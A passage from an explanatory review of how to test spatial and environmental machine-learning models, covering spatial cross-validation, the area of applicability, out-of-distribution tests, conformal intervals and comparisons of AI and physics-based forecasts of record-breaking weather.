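| Where the training points lie | Distances with random folds | Distances with spatial blocks | Error estimate with kNNDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | About right | Much too long | Reliable |
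| Biased, with some areas left out | Too short | Much too long | Reliable |
| Clustered | Too short | Much too long | Reliable |
| Entirely outside the mapped region | Too short | Closer match | Too low |

The paper describes these patterns as points on a continuum from interpolation to extrapolation. A clustered sample can surround the whole map, but predicting in the gaps between clusters poses much the same problem as predicting in a new region. The paper proposes the name "prediction-domain adaptive evaluation" for methods that take account of where the map's cells are as well as the training data.

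Researchers also use cross-validation to select a model's inputs and settings, so the choice of folds affects the final model. With clustered data, random folds can favour models that memorise local patterns. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer therefore recommend matched folds during development. For the final estimate they prefer a separate test set, split off on the same principle, because reusing the development folds can cause leakage. They accept that small datasets often don't allow this.

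### Weighting the test cases

Another way to make a test match the map is to keep the same test cases but weight them differently. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022) weighted test cases by how densely the surrounding area had been sampled, and also modelled the errors geostatistically. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, both approaches considerably over- or underestimated the map's accuracy under some sampling patterns.

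Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, use more information about each case. They describe a prediction task by the environment at the location and its distance from the nearest training point. Their target-weighted cross-validation first generates many test cases with buffers of varying size, so that the cases include short and long distances in as many environments as possible. It sorts each descriptor into classes, such as five bands of elevation, and calculates the share of the map in each class. Then it looks for weights wᵢ, adding up to 1, that give the test cases the same shares:

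Σ wᵢ g(Tᵢ) = m,  and the estimated error is Σ wᵢ Lᵢ

Here g(Tᵢ) records which classes test case i belongs to, Lᵢ is the model's loss on that case, and m lists the map's shares. In the invented biomass example, suppose 100 test cases are close to a plot and 100 are far away. For the clustered map, each close case gets a weight of 0.001 and each far case 0.009, and the weighted average is the correct 56 tonnes.

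These weights serve the same purpose as the ratio q(x)/p(x) that corrects for covariate shift. Estimating that ratio directly is difficult with many inputs, so Brenning and Suesse match each descriptor separately. Combinations of descriptors may therefore not match. For example, a weighted sample could have the same shares of high ground and long distances as the map, but too few cases with both.

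Researchers tested the method on simulated maps with 200 observations scattered at random, grouped in ten clusters or concentrated towards one end of an environmental gradient. The noise in the outcome also increased along that gradient. Only weighting combined with buffered test cases gave a nearly unbiased estimate of the error in all three designs, whether the researchers used target weights or estimated the ratio directly. Matching geographic distances with kNNDM removed the bias for the clustered sample but not for the sample concentrated towards one end of the gradient, where test points could be at the right distances but in the wrong environments.

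This result is less favourable to kNNDM than the one reported by its developers, who include Linnenbrink and Meyer. But the two simulations do not directly conflict. The "biased" sample in the Amazon experiment left out some areas, while Brenning and Suesse, who were also testing their own method, tied their bias to the variable that made prediction harder. The safest reading is that matching distance works when distance is the main difference between the test and the map.

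Brenning and Suesse's real example, nitrogen dioxide in German air, shows that an uneven sample can also make a model look worse than it is. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities than in the countryside, and a linear model's errors had three times the variance in cities. Ordinary cross-validation therefore tested mostly on the hard cases. The weighted estimates of RMSE were typically 15–35% lower, which Brenning and Suesse interpret as removing a pessimistic bias.

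That reading is plausible, but it cannot be checked against the true error because nobody has measured the air in every cell of the German map. The estimate is also less precise than one would expect from 503 stations, because a few rural stations had to represent most of the country. The effective sample size (roughly, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision) was only 63.

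Weighting and matched folds can be used together. In *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (R-bloggers, 2026), Nowosad recommends defining the prediction domain first, then building folds that reflect it, and finally weighting the results by how common each kind of condition is on the map. This order is sensible because researchers need to decide where the map will be used before they can say what the test should resemble.

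### Regions and conditions with no data

All these methods rearrange measurements that already exist. Suppose a land-cover map is 80% lowland and 20% highland, and all the test cases come from the lowland, where the model gets 10% of cells wrong. If e is the unknown error rate in the highland, then

overall error rate = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × e

Without further assumptions, e could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 8% to 28%. More lowland data would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about e. Splitting the data into new folds would not help either, and reweighting is impossible because there are no highland cases to give more weight.

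In the fourth row of the Amazon table, the training points were all outside the mapped region. Both kNNDM and spatial blocks came much closer than random folds to the right distances, but they still underestimated the error because long distances within the sampled region did not reproduce the conditions in the new one. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer found that the estimates were more accurate once they restricted the map to its area of applicability, where the inputs resemble the training data.

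A model can fail in a new region even when its inputs are familiar, because concept shift can give the same inputs a different biomass there. This is one reason to consider geographic distance as well. Anyone who needs to know the error in an unsampled region has to get measurements from it, and even a modest probability sample would let them estimate e instead of guessing it.

### Testing on later years

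Measurements close together in time also tend to be alike. Suppose a well's water level has a correlation of 0.95ᵏ with its level k days earlier. Predicting the level by repeating an old reading then gives a squared correlation of 0.95²ᵏ, which is 0.90 for yesterday's reading, 0.49 for one from a week ago and 0.05 for one from 30 days ago. After a random split, most test days are next to a training day, so a model that can tell which days are neighbours could reach a squared correlation of at least 0.90 on most of the test without having learned anything about rain or pumping.

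As with maps, the right test depends on the use. A random split can be fair for a model that fills isolated gaps in a record, because the neighbouring days will also be available when the model is used. For a forecast 30 days ahead, the training data should stop 30 days before each test day. A land manager who will use a model for five years after its last update needs to know how well it performed in tests one, two, three, four and five years after its training data ended.

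A model meant for unmeasured places in future years has to be tested on new places and new years at once. If the training data include earlier years from the test sites, the model can learn each site's usual level, and if they include the test years from nearby sites, it can learn that a particular summer was dry. The researcher therefore has to exclude from training all records from the test sites and all records from the test years. This reduces the data available. With ten equal groups of sites and ten equal periods, testing on one group in the last period leaves 81% of the records for training, 1% for testing and 18% unused.

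Brenning and Suesse suggest that target weighting could work for forecasts too, with the time since the last training data in place of distance. They also point out that the weights require describing the conditions in which people will use the model, which is hard when those conditions are changing, and that past records contain few rare extremes.

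## Can we tell in advance where predictions will be unreliable?

Even a well-designed test gives one average error for a whole map, but a land manager usually wants to know whether to trust the prediction for one valley, where nobody has measured the outcome. The developer has the inputs for that valley and can check how closely they resemble the training data before anyone acts on the prediction. Other methods use unlabelled cases (inputs without a measured outcome) to estimate a model's accuracy under new conditions, or put an interval around each prediction.

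### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to find the part of a map where the cross-validation error should hold on average. They first put the inputs on a common scale by subtracting each input's training average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then multiply each input by its importance in the model, for instance how much the error grows when they shuffle that input's values. The distance from a new location k to its nearest training point is

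dₖ = minᵢ √[ Σⱼ wⱼ² (xₖⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² / σⱼ² ]

where xₖⱼ is the value of input j at the new location, xᵢⱼ its value at training point i, σⱼ its standard deviation and wⱼ its importance. Dividing dₖ by the average distance between all pairs of training points gives the dissimilarity index (DI). An index of 0 means that some training point has identical inputs. Above 1, even the nearest training point is further away than two training points typically are from each other.

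A hypothetical biomass model has two inputs, temperature (standard deviation 4 °C, importance 2) and annual rainfall (standard deviation 200 mm, importance 1). The average distance between training plots is 2.5.

| Location | Inputs | Nearest training plot | Distance | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 °C, 900 mm | 11 °C, 860 mm | √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54 | 0.22 |
| B | 12 °C, 1,300 mm | 12 °C, 1,100 mm | √(0² + 1²) = 1.00 | 0.40 |
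| C | 18 °C, 800 mm | 14 °C, 800 mm | √(2² + 0²) = 2.00 | 0.80 |

B and C each differ from their nearest plot by one standard deviation in a single input. C's index is twice as high because temperature is twice as important in the model.

The threshold comes from cross-validation. The developer computes the same index for every training plot, using the nearest plot in a different fold, to measure how unfamiliar the test cases were when the error was estimated. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the middle half of the values runs from 0.10 to 0.26, values above 0.26 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.50 are outliers. If the largest remaining value is 0.50, A and B are inside the area of applicability and C is outside.

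This rule is a convention. A preprint of the same paper (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) used the 95th percentile, which set the threshold for one test map at 0.59 instead of the published rule's 0.64. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) still uses the published rule, applying it across the Carpathians to find where a forest model might work beyond its study area.

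### How well the boundary works

To test the method, Meyer and Pebesma simulated 81 outcomes across Europe from real climate data, so they knew the true value everywhere. They sampled each outcome at 25, 50, 75 and 100 random locations, three times at each sample size, and fitted a random forest to each of the 972 samples. The true error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability, but was much larger outside it. In their most detailed example, with 50 training locations and an outcome between 0 and 1, the typical error (RMSE) was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. The Alps and the west coast of Norway were notably unlike the training data.

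Mapmakers often judge uncertainty by how much predictions vary between the trees in a random forest. In the same case, this spread had a different geographic pattern from the true error, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error. Beyond the range of the training data, each tree predicts a constant, so the spread stays the same however far outside that range a new location falls.

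The index is better at marking the area's boundary than at estimating how large the error is at locations inside it. To estimate that error, a developer can sort the cross-validated predictions by index, calculate the error in a moving window and fit a curve that can only rise. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) uses such a curve to map the expected error in plant species richness across South America. A user could then hide every cell whose expected error exceeds a chosen limit. But in the 972 simulations, such estimates explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error inside the area.

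The boundary of the area of applicability also depends on how the cross-validation folds are chosen. Meyer and Pebesma drew another sample of 500 points in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.019 and a small area of applicability, where the true error was 0.022. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.036 and a much larger area, where the true error was 0.046. Random folds therefore gave a fair estimate for a small part of the map, and it would be a mistake to report that estimate for the whole map.

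The index depends only on the nearest training point, so a single odd plot can make a whole type of environment count as familiar. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities to support the assessment*, instead count the training points within the threshold distance. They tested both measures on an artificial outcome for Europe, using 100 training locations either scattered at random or grouped in ten clusters. Inside the area of applicability, they estimated the error from each measure and compared it with the true error, averaged over small groups of similar locations. The index explained 57% of the variation in the true error for the scattered sample and 40% for the clustered one, while the count explained 74% and 71%. The count's advantage makes sense, but this is only one artificial outcome, and for the clustered sample the count greatly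 overestimated the error in some places.

Their scattered sample also shows how much damage a small unfamiliar area can do. Cross-validation gave an error of 0.05, but the true error for the whole map was 0.10. Inside the area of applicability, which covered 90% of the map, it was 0.044. Squared errors average over the map, so the error e in the remaining tenth must satisfy

0.10² ≈ 0.90 × 0.044² + 0.10 × e²

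which gives an e of about 0.29. A tenth of the map produced more than 80% of the squared error, even though the training locations were a random sample.

### What familiar inputs can hide

In these simulations, the climate variables given to the model completely determined the outcome. Real forests also depend on things nobody recorded. Suppose a fourth location, D, has the same temperature and rainfall as a training plot, but loggers cleared half of its trees ten years ago. Its index is 0, and the predicted biomass is about twice the true value. The index would also stay at 0 if beetles killed half the trees after the last survey, because the climate would be the same even though its relation to biomass had changed.

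Leaving out an important input therefore makes the predictions worse and also removes that input from the distance meant to reveal unfamiliar places. The distance can also miss unfamiliar places because its importance weights come from the training data. An input that made little difference there counts for little in the distance, even if it matters greatly in the new region.

The index can also raise false alarms, since a model may happen to predict well for unfamiliar inputs. It also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can move the boundary of the area of applicability a long way. Meyer and Pebesma call this area a precondition for reliable predictions but in no way a guarantee of them.

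### When an out-of-distribution test is really interpolation

Researchers can use the same idea to check whether a test is correctly labelled "out-of-distribution". Li, Rubungo and colleagues did this in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) for models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. Using three databases of physics calculations, they set up more than 700 tests, each of which excluded a whole group of materials from training, such as every material containing magnesium or every crystal with a particular symmetry.

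Most of the tests turned out to be easy. When one element at a time was left out of the training data from the Materials Project, one of the databases, a graph neural network scored an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and simpler boosted trees did so for 68%. Tests that left out a crystal symmetry were even easier. A slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into one of another class, so removing all the cubic crystals from the training data leaves near-copies of them behind.

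Li and colleagues took the list of numbers a model computes to represent each material, compressed it to two dimensions and measured how densely training materials surrounded each test material. When they left magnesium materials out of training, 76% of those materials were still in regions the training data covered well. When they left out oxygen materials, only 13% were, and R² for the other 87% was close to zero. Other researchers had trained models on simpler materials and presented the models' success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. Li and colleagues found that 92% of those test materials were in regions the training data covered, so the test mostly measured interpolation.

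The distinction matters because adding training data had opposite effects in the two situations. Errors on materials with five or more elements kept falling as the training set grew. When hydrogen was left out of training, the error on hydrogen compounds increased fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials. The team had to choose where to separate covered from uncovered regions, and density did not track error exactly, but these opposite trends are hard to explain if both tests measure the same ability.

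The same objection applies to environmental tests on a "new continent" or a "new year". Developers who report such a test should also report the share of test cases that fell outside the area of applicability, and the error for those cases alone.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Another approach looks for patterns across many models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared image models on ordinary test data and on shifted data, including satellite pictures and the iWildCam camera-trap photographs. Models that were more accurate on the ordinary data were usually more accurate on the shifted data, and the relation was close to a straight line across designs, training times and amounts of training data. The relation was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for tissue samples.

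Every model on the line may still lose 20 points of accuracy after the shift. A line through models of very different quality is also little help in ranking models that are almost equally good, so it is consistent with the finding of D'Amour and colleagues that fifty versions of one network had nearly equal test scores but ranked differently on pixelated pictures.

Fitting the accuracy line normally requires labels from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that instead uses how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. The developer measures this agreement on ordinary test data and on unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, then fits a line through the results, with one point per pair. When the networks' accuracies fall close to a line, the agreement line has almost the same slope and intercept. The developer can then use the agreement line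 to estimate each network's accuracy in the new conditions from its known accuracy on the ordinary test data.

The lines are straight after a probit transform, which replaces each percentage with the matching point on a standard bell curve. For example, suppose that agreement gives the line

probit(new accuracy) = 0.9 × probit(test accuracy) − 0.5

A network with 90% test accuracy has a probit of 1.28, which the line converts to 0.65, or an accuracy of 74%. In the datasets where the relation for accuracy was weak, the relation for agreement was weak too, so a weak relation for agreement is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. The method applies to classifiers, though, and not directly to models of biomass or river flow, whose numerical outputs rarely match exactly.

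Higher accuracy on the ordinary test can also go with lower accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this reversal in an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour usually, but not always, matched their label. It appeared when some training labels were wrong, the networks fitted every label, and colour was a poorer guide in the new data. Training on correct labels or stopping training early restored the usual relation, in which the two accuracies rise together. The reversal also appeared with satellite images. Field data often contain both wrong labels and shortcuts like colour, so this is a practical concern.

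The materials tests give some evidence from outside image recognition. Li and colleagues found that models with better ordinary scores generally also did better when an element was missing from training. But a language model that read text descriptions of crystals did worst in most of those tests, despite scoring slightly higher than boosted trees on the ordinary one. Random forests had the lowest ordinary score of the five methods on the same database, yet came first or second when the missing element was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. The relation between the two kinds of score failed in the hardest cases, where a developer would most want to rely on it.

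### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction, with a guarantee that holds even if the model is poor. The developer sets aside n labelled cases that played no part in fitting, calculates the model's absolute error on each and sorts the errors. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error. In general, for a permitted miss rate α, the developer takes the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and then

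P(the outcome is in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the 99 others were equally likely to arrive in any order. If so, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

This is an average over all cases, and it can hide large differences. Suppose the intervals contain the true biomass at 95% of lowland sites and 70% of highland sites:

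original region, 20% highland: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

new region, 60% highland: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

In the new region, the intervals are as wide as before but fail to contain the true value twice as often. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the developer can restore the coverage guarantee by weighting the errors on the set-aside data by q(x)/p(x), the same ratio that corrects a test score for covariate shift, provided the weights are correct. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of site that are missing from the set-aside data or for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

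Clustered field data violate exchangeability because plots near a road are not interchangeable with cells from all over a map. A random sample of map cells would solve both this problem and that of measuring map accuracy.

The simplest conformal intervals also have the same width everywhere, so a prediction for an unfamiliar valley looks as certain as any other. A developer can make the intervals wider where inputs are less familiar by dividing each error by the error expected at that case's dissimilarity index before ranking the errors. This is sensible, but the guarantee still covers only new cases that are exchangeable with the set-aside ones.

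### What to do with a warning

If the index is above the threshold, the cross-validation error is not evidence of how accurate the prediction is at this location, though the prediction may still be right. Meyer and Pebesma recommend showing predictions only inside the area of applicability. This is reasonable for a published map, because readers will otherwise apply the printed accuracy to every cell. But someone may have to make a decision about the valley anyway, and a blank cell gives them no information.

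A poor prediction can still be useful. The graph neural network trained without oxygen compounds consistently overestimated their formation energy, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so they could have helped a chemist choose which compounds to study first. Li and colleagues knew this only because they had the true values. A user who has only a warning that the predictions are unreliable cannot tell whether the ranking is sound.

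A warning best supports collecting more data, because measurements can fill a gap in coverage. Before travelling, a field team can also add proposed sites to the calculation to see how the area of applicability would grow. In the invented example, a new plot at 17 °C and 820 mm would lower location C's index from 0.80 to about 0.20, if the weights and the average distance stayed the same. C would then be inside the area, but its prediction would depend on a single similar plot, so the team should measure several. The hydrogen result is a reason to place these plots in the unfamiliar environment rather than in environments the data already cover.

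A high dissimilarity index is no reason to think that a process-based model, or a simple regional average, would do better at the same place, because the index describes only the original model's training data. Using another model as a fallback requires evidence that it has performed better on comparable cases, or good grounds for believing that its equations still hold at that place. Weather forecasters can check this more easily than most, because they can run machine-learning and physics-based models side by side and compare both with the record-breaking weather that follows.

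## Do AI weather models fail on record-breaking events?

Several teams have compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather and disagree about which are better. An AI weather model such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather or FuXi uses the current state of the global atmosphere to predict its state some hours later, then repeats the step to forecast further ahead. These models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Researchers usually compare them with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The system's single high-resolution forecast is called HRES.

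### Three AI models against HRES

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested the three AI models on record heat, cold and wind over land outside Antarctica. A value in the test year counted as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. On a grid with cells about 28 km wide, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

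Over all days of 2020, the AI models mostly did better than HRES. All three had smaller wind errors at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast was made), and all except Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days.

The AI forecasts were too cool during record heat and too warm during record cold, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. They also predicted fewer records than occurred. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. The pattern also held in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones. However, the number of records overstates the independent evidence, because one heatwave can break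 records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells.

Tandon (2026) wrote in the Carbon Brief article *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that the study showed AI models cannot forecast record-breaking weather as well as traditional ones. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of the study, said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

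### Taking the strong storms out of training

Comparing forecasts with records cannot show why the forecasts are too mild. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) instead retrained an AI model, FourCastNet, after deleting from its training data every moment when sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. Each test combined the 20 storms with five training runs and 51 slightly different starting states, for a total of 5,100 forecasts.

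The version trained on all the data forecast the storms' development fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong tropical storms, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. A third version, trained without a random quarter of the data but with all the strong storms, did about as well as the full version, so the smaller training set does not explain the second version's errors.

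All these versions predicted ordinary global weather about equally well, and the full version and the one without strong storms predicted storm tracks about equally well. A standard test would therefore not have revealed the fault, much as held-back data did not distinguish between the models described by D'Amour and colleagues.

The deprived version's training data included pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help its forecasts. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour, and the relationship between wind and pressure also differs. Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean was useful. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms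 in that ocean. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the fully trained version.

They also checked a physical relation that cyclones approximately obey above the layer of air near the surface:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here, r is the distance from the storm's centre, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, V is the wind speed around the centre, g is gravity, and f is the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both the full and deprived versions broke this relation. Since the full version still forecast storm strength fairly well, breaking the relation cannot by itself explain why the deprived version failed.

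The result comes from a single early model, FourCastNet. The team expects it to apply to other models that learn in a similar way, but retraining those would be expensive.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a 100 by 100 km area around Dubai received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The most that area had received in GraphCast's training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that GraphCast still forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly accurately.

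Sun and colleagues propose that GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere, a process they call translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type between 20° and 50° north with at least as much rain. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai was also sensitive to inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This sensitivity is weak evidence for translocation, because it shows which inputs affect a forecast but reveals little about which past storms the model learned from. To settle the question, the team would have had to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms, which they did not do because of the cost.

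FuXi was also trained on ERA5, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm, so having similar storms in the training data is not enough. GraphCast itself did poorly on the five wettest storms of this type in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023, each of which brought more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. In October 2026, the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth publicised the Dubai finding in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. That title is too broad unless it means events unprecedented in one region.

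The Dubai case also complicates the test by Zhang and colleagues. A temperature that breaks the record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain, and a global model is trained on data from both places. Predicting some local records may therefore be closer to interpolation than it looks, as with the supposedly new materials that Li and colleagues found closely resembled materials in the training data.

### How choosing only record days distorts a score

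In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison with HRES is between two different kinds of forecast. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, because that average minimises the expected error. HRES calculates a single possible course of the weather, which may include an extreme.

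Suppose that the information available today implies a 90% chance of 35 °C and a 10% chance of 41 °C, and that the standing record is 38 °C. The average is 35.6 °C. Over many such days, the mean squared errors are

always forecasting 35.6 °C: 0.9 × 0.6² + 0.1 × 5.4² = 3.24

always forecasting 41 °C: 0.9 × 6² + 0.1 × 0² = 32.4

The constant forecast of 41 °C is ten times worse overall, but it is perfect on record-breaking days. Scoring forecasts only on those days therefore rewards a forecaster who always predicts a record, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

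The forecast of 35.6 °C also never predicts a record, although it is the best possible forecast of the average. An AI model can therefore predict too few records even if it extrapolates well. The growing shortfall can also occur in a model that extrapolates well. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an ideal forecast of the average underpredicts more as researchers select more extreme outcomes. If temperatures follow a bell curve and the ideal forecast captures 90% of their variance, it will on average be 1 °C too low on days that turn out 10 °C above normal, and 1.5 °C too low on days 15 °C above normal. A shortfall that grows linearly is therefore poor evidence of a cap.

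But this does not fully explain why HRES won. Consider a forecaster who picks one of the two outcomes at random, with the correct odds:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Mean squared error, record days |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average, 35.6 °C | 3.24 | 29.16 |
| Always 41 °C | 32.4 | 0 |
| One outcome picked at random | 6.48 | 32.4 |

The random pick predicts the right number of records, but its error is larger than that of the average, even on record days. Being one possible outcome is therefore not enough to give HRES an advantage in squared error. To have one, it must also have predicted extremes more often than their probability justified, had better information about when they would occur, or been compared with AI models whose forecasts were milder than the true average.

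Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran further checks. In one, they compared HRES with a version of GraphCast only where both had forecast a record, and HRES was again more accurate. This avoids selecting cases by outcome, but it leaves out every false alarm that only HRES raised.

Their better check used precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down to trace the trade-off between the two. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind. This check accounts for false alarms, and the shifts can compensate for forecasts that are too mild, so the forecaster's dilemma alone does not explain the original finding.

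### Rankings that change with the score

Zhongwei Zhang, who led the original study, is also second author of a later paper that qualifies it. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer model called Aurora on the records of 2022. They checked all four against the same data. For heat, pooled over lead times of one to ten days, they found:

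| Model | Actual records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught the most heat records partly because it forecast 50% more of them than occurred. But it also missed the fewest cold and wind records while forecasting about the right number of each, so overforecasting doesn't fully explain its advantage. HRES missed 62% of wind records, while each of the AI models missed more than 90%.

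The team then scored the same forecasts in several ways. HRES generally did best on squared error over record days alone. It did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times on a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms. The weighted score is also biased, because it penalises false alarms more than misses of the same size. If the record is 38 °C, forecasting 35 °C when 41 °C occurs adds (41 − 38)² = 9 points of error, while forecasting 41 °C when 35 °C occurs adds 27. The score still favours models that predict the average.

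A third method first converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities, using the temperatures that followed forecasts of each size. It measures how much information the forecasts contain, so a model that is always three degrees too low is not penalised. By this measure, HRES was no longer consistently better than the other models. The models' forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes, except for Pangu-Weather's, which contained the least.

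In an earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 2020, one of the years in the original study. They found that AI forecasts, especially those of GraphCast and FuXi, were more informative than HRES in most settings, including some with air pressure and rain. They fitted the conversion on the test data, so their scores show the best a forecaster could get from each model.

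Which raw forecast is more useful depends on how much harm a missed record does compared with a false alarm. For every 100 heat records in the table, HRES missed about 47 and raised about 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed about 73 and raised about 11. HRES had 26 fewer misses but 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which may well be true of deadly heat. But a forecaster using Aurora could issue a warning whenever its forecast came within a degree or two of the record, which would change the trade-off. To decide when to warn, the forecaster needs the probability of a record.

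### Forecasts that give probabilities

Forecasting services estimate such probabilities with an ensemble, a set of forecasts of different possible outcomes. In the invented example, about five members of a good 50-member ensemble would predict 41 °C. ECMWF makes its ensemble by running its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting states. Newer AI models can produce ensembles too, and training them on whole distributions avoids rewarding them for predicting the average.

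Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022 at lead times of up to five days. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble predicted, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every ECMWF member's prediction, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier.

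These percentages also cover only days when a record was broken, and an ensemble with an absurdly wide spread would miss none of those records. A second reason not to read them as a failure of physics is that a simple statistical correction lowered them. Wessel and colleagues based the correction on the ECMWF ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019, and it reduced the share of records above every member to 9–16%. The raw ensemble's spread was too narrow, and its members were too often too cool.

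The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none), is a fairer measure. In the invented example,

forecasting 10%: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

forecasting 100%: 0.1 × 0² + 0.9 × 1² = 0.90

forecasting 0%: 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × 0² = 0.10

Exaggerating cannot improve this score on average. At a lead time of three days, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the raw ECMWF ensemble on record heat, WeatherGen 21% better and the corrected ECMWF ensemble 14% better. The AI ensembles were also well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched how often records were broken. For every 100 records that WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, about 97 occurred, compared with 148 for the raw ECMWF ensemble and 72 for the corrected one, so the correction was too strong.

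Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to face similar problems because they learn from the same historical data. Any such problem was too small to make their forecasts of heat in 2022 worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. But Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years 1979–2017, and WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021, so some of the "records" may have been within the range of its training data.

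Van Velthoven and colleagues closed that gap by taking records from 1979–2021. They also measured how far beyond the record each new value went:

depth = (new value − old record) / s

where s is the standard deviation of that month's yearly extremes at that place. If the old record is 40 °C and s is 1.5 °C, a temperature of 43 °C has a depth of 2. Judged against ERA5, the four AI ensembles they tested did better than ECMWF's for heat and cold at almost every depth and lead time. For heat, their advantage grew with depth, partly because the ECMWF ensemble predicted very deep records too often. For wind, it shrank as records became deeper and lead times longer. The team used cells about 170 km wide, which smooth out local peaks, so the results say little about the hottest valley or the strongest gust.

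### Disagreement about which records fell

All these scores need a true temperature for every cell, commonly taken from either ERA5 or the analysis from which HRES starts. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were records in both. Many of the records found in only one dataset were close together in place and time.

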